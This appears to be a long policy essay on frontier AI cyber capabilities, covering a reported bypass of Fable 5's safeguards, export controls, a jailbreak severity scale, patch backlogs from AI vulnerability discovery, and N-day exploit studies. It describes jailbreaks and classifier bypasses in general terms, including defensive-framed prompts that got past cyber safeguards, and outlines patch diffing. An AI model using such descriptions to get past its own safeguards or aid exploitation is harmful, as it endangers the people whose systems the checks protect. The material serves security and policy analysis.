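When human testers attack the safeguards, developers often report how many hours the testers spent. Suppose a developer announces that testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If the chance of success is the same in every hour and a jailbreak takes *h* hours to find on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000/*h*), which is 5% when *h* is about 334. The announcement is therefore good evidence that a jailbreak takes more than about 334 hours to find on average, but ten attackers working eight-hour days would put in 334 hours in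 just over four days.

Hours of testing aren't interchangeable. One person may need 50 hours to learn how a set of classifiers reacts before finding a jailbreak, and a thousand volunteers with an hour each would never find it. Testers also get further in the same time if they know how the safeguards work or can see which layer blocked them. The total is much more informative if the developer also reports how many people took part, how experienced they were and how long the most persistent ones kept going.

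Anthropic's experience with an earlier set of classifiers is a reason to be cautious about such totals. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that they withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by about 183 testers, an average of 16 hours each. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the challenge had eight levels, each requiring an answer to a forbidden question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One participant got through all eight with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration may not have used exactly the same classifiers as the earlier test, but the 3,000 hours had clearly not ruled out such a jailbreak.

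The word "universal" also limits the claim. A technique that unblocks only one kind of harmful task isn't universal, and by FAR.AI's definition neither is one that works on 70% of requests. Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. By then, a much narrower bypass had led the US government to restrict the model.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

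Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever put on a model, and in the month before launch Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Researchers at Amazon still found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

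After learning of Amazon's report, the government applied export controls to both models on Friday 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says this included foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm calls the order the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

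The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software also lost access, and Greenberg Traurig warned them that an internal tool could break the rules just by passing a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

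Little is publicly known about the government's reasons for the order, which a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued. Most of the explanation came from Anthropic, which said on 12 June that officials were concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on certain cyber tasks, including finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

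There is a better case for acting quickly. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, and somebody had got past part of them within three days. Officials could not have known immediately whether the same prompts would unblock something worse. But the order restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with that worry, because if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass.

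### What the bypass had unblocked

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It gave the same tasks to other models to see whether Fable 5 had done anything they could not. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, could also write the same demonstration of the one exploit.

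Anthropic concluded from this that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart. It classed the bypass as a minor jailbreak, the mildest of three categories. A minor jailbreak gets a request through the safety margin, where the classifiers block tasks that are probably harmless. The other two categories are narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks.

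The comparison is strong evidence that attackers gained very little from the outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. If Amazon's researchers chose easy flaws, weaker models would match Fable 5 on them even if the same prompts also worked on hard ones. A better test would try the technique on Fable 5 with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other available models can't. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts the other models needed or whether they got any hints. Its conclusion may well be right, but the company had a lot of money at stake in reaching it.

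Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view after reading the report on the bypass. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests", and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Anthropic had given her the report and asked for her opinion, but she said it wasn't paying her. Willison, a software developer, added that non-technical officials had heard for months about models that could "craft cyber attacks" and now seemed ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

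Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most and calls the government's response outsized, though it admits knowing very little about the specifics. It also mentions a claim that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours, which may help explain the alarm in Washington. If true, this was evidence of the underlying model's abilities, not of what Amazon's prompts had unblocked.

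### The new classifier

Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it worked with the government on a new classifier to block it. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 may still answer in rare cases, but Anthropic says those answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Somebody who kept trying would eventually get an answer, but that matters little if the answers are useless. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. To measure how well the classifier handles variations on that technique, testers would need attacks that Anthropic hadn't used in training.

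Researchers from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, CAISI's view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the order. CAISI may have been more confident in them than the officials who wrote the order, or it may have reached its view only after the review.

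On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine reports that these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, after 19 days off the market. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the comparison tests or the new classifier did more to persuade the government.

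The classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. This fits Moussouris's argument. If the bypass consisted of defensive requests, a classifier that blocks it will also tend to block people who are fixing their own software. Attackers lose little, since they can get the same results from Kimi K2.7. The change made sense as a way to get the model back on sale, but on Anthropic's own evidence it did very little for security.

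### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Amazon's report arrived, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Security teams have long rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal for a similar scale as a sign that AI developers have learned what people who manage software vulnerabilities worked out years ago.

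Anthropic published an early draft in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. The three levels in between are low, medium and high. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To choose a level, assessors score the jailbreak on four axes:

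| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
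| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is high when the model's output helps people who are already good at hacking, while weaponization is easy when the user doesn't have to be good at prompting AI models. Capability gain falls if the model produces many wrong answers along with the right ones, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell them apart.

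Assessors add up the four scores to get an initial level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Assessors can raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, if the developer can't fix it soon, or if it becomes worse in combination with another known jailbreak.

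Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe cases, such as one that somebody is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

The Amazon finding would score above zero for breadth because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Techzine considered the technique trivial, which suggests a high score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability would have risen once the press described the technique, which only Amazon, Anthropic and the government had known about until then. But if Anthropic's comparison tests are right, the capability gain is zero, which makes the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

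The result therefore depends entirely on the comparison with other models. If government testers had shown that Fable 5 found even one of the flaws much more reliably than any weaker model, the capability gain might have been 1, and the high scores on other axes would have counted. A small disagreement about one flaw could therefore raise the finding by more than one level. Because the rating is so sensitive, assessors should publish which models they compared, how many attempts each one had and how much those attempts cost.

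The developer also has an interest in a low rating. The rule against lowering the initial level doesn't prevent underrating, since a developer can score the capability gain too low from the start. CAISI or another outside tester could repeat the comparison if it has access to the technique and the model.

Even an agreed scale might not have prevented the order of 12 June. Officials had the report before anyone had finished testing weaker models, so nobody could yet have scored the most important axis. But the scale would have given officials a specific question to ask Anthropic. Testers could perhaps have answered it in days, because the comparison needed only a handful of models and flaws that Amazon had already identified.

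### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which many Java programs use to keep logs. Researchers discovered it in December 2021, and the US standards institute NIST gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024).

In Anthropic's first hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and uses it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had an unknown way into a huge number of systems. If the technique worked only for this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But assessors could raise the level, since Anthropic gives a new and critical flaw in widely used software as an example of when to do so.

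Anthropic then imagines the same jailbreak today. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so a model that finds it gives an attacker no capability gain. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, although the model has done the same thing. The flaw still has a CVSS score of 10, because CVSS rates the damage a flaw can do, while CJS rates what an attacker gains by getting past a model's safeguards.

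A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it has the same drawback as Anthropic's moving line for vulnerability searches. If assessors count the two models FAR.AI broke for under $300 as existing tools, jailbreaks of every other model get lower ratings. Ratings also go out of date. A technique rated CJS-3 in July might deserve CJS-1 by December, so assessors should always record the date of a rating and the models used for comparison.

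### From Anthropic's draft to an industry draft

Anthropic put its draft to use straight away by opening a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. The company uses the four axes to measure the impact of the jailbreaks they report, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal.

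The wider industry has not adopted CJS under that name, but a similar framework may replace it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's proposal strikingly similar, but the publication could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new framework.

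The Forum uses much the same four axes under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. It combines capability gain and capability scope into severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery into likelihood. Severity and likelihood together give a final rating from low to critical. As in Anthropic's draft, the capability gain limits the rest, and the baseline moves as other models improve.

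The Forum has also made some of the scores more specific. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without being redesigned, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets the top score for capability gain if the jailbroken model can do about as much as it could with no safeguards. Testers can measure this by running the same tasks on the jailbroken model and a version without safeguards, which is easier than comparing the model with every tool an attacker might have. They still need that wider comparison to give a zero, which means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools.

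By that standard, too, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero can still be harmful, and that a company should handle it through its normal policies and security processes. That seems about right for a bypass whose results every model in Anthropic's comparison could match.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0 of the framework against different jailbreaks and refine it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

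## Getting flaws fixed before the capability spreads

Withholding a model's hacking abilities only delays attackers, because other companies will eventually release models with the same abilities. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April 2026 to make use of the delay. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers, about 50 partners by May, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) made the case for the project on behalf of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. He wrote that attackers have long targeted open-source code and that AI models were now finding flaws in some of the most heavily secured systems in the world.

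The partners maintain software that many other organisations rely on, so one fix can protect a great many people. After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

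The head start protects the hypothetical furniture maker only if the flaw in its upload program is fixed before an attacker gets a comparable model. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, and write and release a fix, and then the furniture maker has to install it. The company updates its server only twice a year, so installation alone could take six months.

### From a finding to a public report

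Anthropic uses coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a vulnerability privately to the software's maintainers and publishing the details only after it is fixed or a deadline passes. When a model finds a possible vulnerability, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces it, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and then writes a detailed report for the maintainers.

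The maintainers normally have 90 days to release a patch. If they release one sooner, Anthropic waits about another 45 days before publishing, which gives users time to install it. The longest wait under the usual rule is about 135 days, when the patch comes out on day 90. Without a deadline, maintainers could ignore a report indefinitely. But if they miss the deadline, attackers learn from the publication about a flaw that has no patch yet. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, notes that Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its deadlines.

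In April, Anthropic had people validate every report before sending it. By November, it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports (63%) straight to maintainers without an independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and skipping the check gets reports out sooner. But Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives, so maintainers now do more of the checking. Many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports.

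### The backlog

When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, recorded the counts from Anthropic's public dashboard as of 22 May, but the May count of candidates comes from Anthropic's Glasswing update. The latest counts come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. The percentages are calculated.

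| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the November candidates. They confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real, but that figure includes duplicates of known flaws and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms had reported 1,862 of the confirmed findings to maintainers. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs have not been reported because nobody has had time.

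In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the others were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the first reason no longer applied to reports made by 22 May, because the longest normal wait for them had ended by 4 October. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Duplicates and unannounced fixes could raise this share, but it would probably still be low.

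Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing, so the real backlog is smaller. The November totals are slightly inconsistent with earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of reports had fallen since October because the company found many duplicates and stopped counting them.

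Anthropic also said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported had a patch by then. The average leaves out bugs that maintainers were still working on or hadn't started, so it understates how long a typical report takes to fix.

Companies can fix flaws much faster in their own code, because they don't have to report them to outsiders or wait for volunteers. Business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, a tool based on the weaker Opus 4.7. A head start is therefore worth far more to a company with its own engineers than to an open-source project that a few people maintain in their spare time.

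The low patch count made some outsiders suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to trust a company that wouldn't release details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's crash tests suggest otherwise, but they compared only its own models. His complaint about secrecy is weaker now that the dashboard names many flaws whose disclosure period has ended, but his observation about patching has held up well.

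Waiting to report a flaw also risks someone else finding it first. Among the findings Anthropic has made public, VulnCheck counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the security firm AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic's report. An attacker could have found these flaws too, and would have kept them secret.

### How a patch helps attackers

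Suppose the maintainers of the upload program fix it by adding a check that a photograph's name is no longer than 1,000 bytes. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one can work out that longer names trigger the flaw. Security researchers call this patch diffing. It is harder when the source code is secret, but specialists can still compare the compiled programs. Releasing the fix therefore shows attackers how to break into systems that haven't installed it.

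Whether a patch reduces harm therefore depends on how quickly people install it. In the example below, which uses invented figures, 10,000 companies use the program. Until a company installs the patch, it has a certain chance each month of being broken into through the flaw.

| Situation | Monthly chance | Time exposed | Companies broken into |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Secret flaw that few attackers could find | 0.1% | 24 months | 237 |
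| Public patch, installed after a week | 5% | ¼ month | 127 |
| Public patch, installed after three months | 5% | 3 months | 1,426 |
| Secret flaw, once many attackers have a strong model | 2% | 24 months | 3,842 |

Releasing a patch that companies take three months to install does six times as much harm as keeping the flaw secret, if few attackers could find the flaw on their own. If strong models are about to become common, releasing the same patch is much better than doing nothing. Finding flaws faster without installing fixes faster can therefore do harm in the short run and still be the right choice.

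### Anthropic's N-day study

Attackers used to need time to turn a patch into an exploit. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and a 2020 Mandiant analysis found that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models shorten that time.

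The researchers first tested the models on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainers' own test for the flaw because it could have revealed the answer. The models had no internet access. Each model first had to write an input that crashed the old version but not the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine couldn't normally reach. It had three attempts at each stage, with up to 3 million tokens per attempt.

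The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. The models worked from Microsoft's public advisories, the compiled files, and code that software had reconstructed from those files. To succeed, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Model | Firefox: crash, of 18 | Firefox: exploit | Windows: crash, of 21 | Windows: full control |
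|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, counting only its fastest attempt at each flaw. Mozilla publishes a fix in its source code before it releases the updated browser, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. A criminal with this model could have had an exploit long before ordinary users could install the fix. Mozilla has since started releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly.

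The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. It gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Companies that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider, because the ratings reflect what human researchers can do.

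Xiao and colleagues show that turning patches into working exploits, which used to take specialists weeks, can now take hours. They also conclude that one person with no specialised expertise can do this for a month of patches in an afternoon, which goes further than their results. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each test, and specialists built the software it worked in. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protection, and the Windows exploits only help someone who already has an account on the machine. Anthropic had also turned the safeguards off.

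Patch installation hasn't sped up to match. With Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses, an update is typically available to 90% of a company's devices after seven days, and the service forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast by current standards. Factory controllers and medical devices often take much longer, because they are hard to switch off for maintenance or only the manufacturer can update them.

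### How long the head start lasts

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it or monitor how people use private copies, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders' head start on a dangerous ability therefore ends when a comparable open-weight model comes out, and may end sooner if someone steals a closed model or breaks its safeguards.

To estimate the delay, AISI matched leading open models with older closed models that had similar results, then counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On AISI's ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September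 2025, so the head start seems to be shrinking.

AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat shorter. The comparison also doesn't account for price, which matters to anyone making many attempts. AISI estimated that a long run on the range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model was weaker on the range, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

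In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | – |
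| ExploitBench, exploits that ran code of the model's choice | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best closed models, but it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which no model had done before April. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can now run the model.

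These results fit AISI's earlier estimate. Kimi K3 completed almost the same number of steps as Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 on the same range and came out about five months earlier. The Decoder also considers the assessment consistent with a gap of four to seven months.

If the gap holds, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Astra, which solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy range, between January and April 2027, or between March and July 2027 with the older gap of 6 to 10 months. These projections are rough, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden improvement it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 had not shown one in July.

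The patching times above show roughly what defenders can do with a head start of four to seven months. Two weeks for a fix, 19 days until its release and 11 days until a forced restart add up to 44 days. These figures come from different products, but they suggest that a well-run project whose users update automatically can finish with months to spare. With the same first two steps, the furniture maker would have the fix installed after about four months on average, and after seven in the worst case. That would use up the whole head start, even before counting the time needed to find and confirm the flaw. Most of the open-source flaws in Anthropic's backlog don't yet have a fix to install.

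### AISI's search of its own cloud

AISI has itself used frontier AI to look for flaws in its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a copy of the institute's research platform, which held no real data. In this search, mentioned earlier, a model found a five-step route to other users' work for less than £150. Staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and they tried three search methods.

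The simplest method was to have a coding agent review the source code. It took almost no preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many described problems that were minor, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere. The most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method ended up taking the most human time. In the other two methods, an autonomous agent attacked the running platform, or a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Both needed more preparation and found the five-step route.

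The search also tested AISI's alerting systems. A basic commercial system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other identities. Organisations that rely on a basic system could run the same test on it.

AISI owned the platform, so it was able to quickly fix the flaws it found. Every model it used, not only the strongest, found something worth fixing. Defenders can therefore benefit without a place in Glasswing, but they need engineers who know the system well enough to recognise a false alarm. AISI is only one case, and a favourable one, because it is a government institute with specialist staff, while the furniture maker has no such engineers.

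### Who gains more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software millions of random inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but open-source projects now depend on them for protection. Similarly, developers can have a model check new code before release. The best argument for the defenders is that catching a flaw at that point avoids the slow work of disclosure and patching, and gives attackers no chance to use it.

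The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect, though, because a fuzzer only finds crashes and somebody still has to build the exploit, whereas the best models do both. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release these models carelessly, and they expect a difficult transition even if developers are careful.

How much early repairs help depends on how many flaws are left. If attackers' models mostly find the same flaws as defenders' models, each repair leaves attackers with fewer to exploit, but if the supply is practically endless, they can use others. The cases where somebody fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it suggest that separate searches find some of the same flaws. But after Mozilla's repairs to Firefox with Mythos Preview, OpenAI still reported another 81 unknown vulnerabilities there. Some may have been in new code,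 but a search with one model evidently misses flaws that another can find. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the supply of flaws, for example by rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust that prevent most memory errors.

Epoch AI found a spike in the vulnerabilities published by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, and attributes at least part of it to flaws becoming easier to find. The spike doesn't show whether defenders are gaining on attackers, because more published flaws mean more repairs but also more patches for customers to install and for attackers to study.

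Many break-ins don't depend on new flaws. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports, from the NCSC's annual review of British cyber security, that 88% of incidents in large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote-access services. Patches do little against phishing or a stolen password. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and at greater scale.

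Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that the shrinking gap between closed and open models is about to change the balance between attack and defence. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in this view, but AISI's measurements support his premise. For the next year or so, attackers will probably have the advantage over anyone who updates software slowly. Defenders already seem to be ahead where a company controls its own code and its users get updates automatically, as with Firefox and AISI's platform.

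The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also tells them to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and to take old systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored. Few small companies could deal with vulnerabilities that quickly by hand. The furniture maker would probably gain more from turning on automatic updates than from access to any model.

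## Making a demonstration that others can check

Few of the people who have to act on a red team's findings can repeat its tests. A minister or a company board is more likely to see a demonstration, such as a three-minute video of a model taking over the hypothetical furniture maker's server. Even a genuine video can alarm viewers without helping them decide what to do, because it doesn't show whether the flaw could have been found without the model or how often the model failed. If a free scanner would have found the same flaw, restricting the model would achieve little, and the furniture maker just needs to install the update. If the takeover was the only success in 500 attempts, the threat is much smaller than if 450 had succeeded.

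### Six questions for a policymaker

A policymaker could put six questions to anyone who presents such a result:

1. Is the target software that people really use, up to date and with its normal defences on?
2. How did older models and existing tools do on the same task?
3. How many attempts did the testers make, and what did all of them cost?
4. What did the model fail to do?
5. Were the model's safeguards on or off?
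6. Do the main limits appear next to the headline result?

Anthropic's April 2026 post on Mythos Preview, by Carlini and colleagues, does fairly well on these questions:

| Question | What the post reports | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Real, current software for the zero-days, but a test program without the browser's sandbox for the Firefox exploits | Partly |
| Comparison | Opus 4.6 on the same Firefox flaws, and years of fuzzing that had missed the FFmpeg flaw | Mostly |
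| Attempts | Totals for OpenBSD (about 1,000 runs, under $20,000) and FFmpeg (several hundred runs, about $10,000), but only a rough number for Firefox | Mostly |
| Failures | No working exploit for a flaw in virtual-machine software, and none over a network for Linux | Yes |
| Safeguards | Safeguards against the most dangerous outputs are described as future work | Only by implication |
| Limits | The missing Firefox sandbox is in a footnote | Partly |

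The most serious weakness is that the main text reports that the model wrote 181 working Firefox exploits, but the fact that none of them had to get past the sandbox appears only in a footnote. Even without a test against the sandbox, a policymaker could reasonably have concluded in April that models had become much better at writing exploits and that defenders needed time to prepare.

### When proof would help an attacker

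The most convincing proof of a software flaw is an exploit that an expert can run, but an attacker could use the same exploit. Because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws by April, Carlini and colleagues described several without naming the affected programs, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the result "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

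Publishing only part of the evidence doesn't fully solve the problem, because even the name of the program and the affected component would show attackers where to search. In the Fudan University tests, such hints roughly doubled GPT-5.5's success at exploiting web applications.

The conflict eases once a patch is available, though users still need time to install it. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library. The exploit could make a fake bank website look legitimate. The maintainers had already fixed the flaw, but Anthropic said it would release the full technical analysis only in the coming weeks.

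Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. These attacks don't affect production systems, so they can be published straight away. But checking such a result takes a lot of work, even with every detail available. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of the methods cost about $100,000 in model use, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

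### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic used cryptographic hashes to show that it had evidence it couldn't yet publish. If it had found the flaw in the furniture maker's upload program, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Anthropic writes a report on the flaw, or saves the malformed file that exploits it.
2. It runs this document through SHA-3, a public formula that turns any file into a string of fixed length. The strings in the April post have 56 characters. Changing one comma in the report would give a completely different string.
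3. It publishes the string, called a hash, and keeps the document secret.
4. After the maintainers have fixed the flaw, it publishes the document.
5. Anyone can run the document through SHA-3 and check that the result matches the hash published months earlier.

Attackers can't recover the document from its hash. Anthropic can't replace the document later unless it prepared two documents with the same hash in advance. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or more than 160 million years on a computer that tried a billion billion documents a second.

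A match therefore proves that Anthropic had this exact document when it published the hash. It doesn't prove that the document is true, and Carlini and colleagues note that the hashed files "could be empty". To test the claim, somebody has to run the malformed file through the old version of the upload program. Even a successful run wouldn't show how many attempts the model needed or whether a person helped it.

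A company could also publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the ten findings that proved correct. Anthropic has tried to prevent this with a public ledger, started in May, that lists a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, and it promises never to remove a hash. However, if the company withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, outsiders see only the hash and its date, so they can't tell whether the report was wrong or a duplicate.

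The ledger's dates aren't independent evidence either. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. To prove that a hash existed by a given date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone other than Anthropic had saved by then.

### How many hashes Anthropic has opened

The April post contained 15 hashes. They covered two chains of browser exploits, a way around a phone's lock screen, and several flaws in operating systems and encryption libraries, among other things. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. By 17 July 2026, it had replaced none of them. This didn't necessarily break the promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August.

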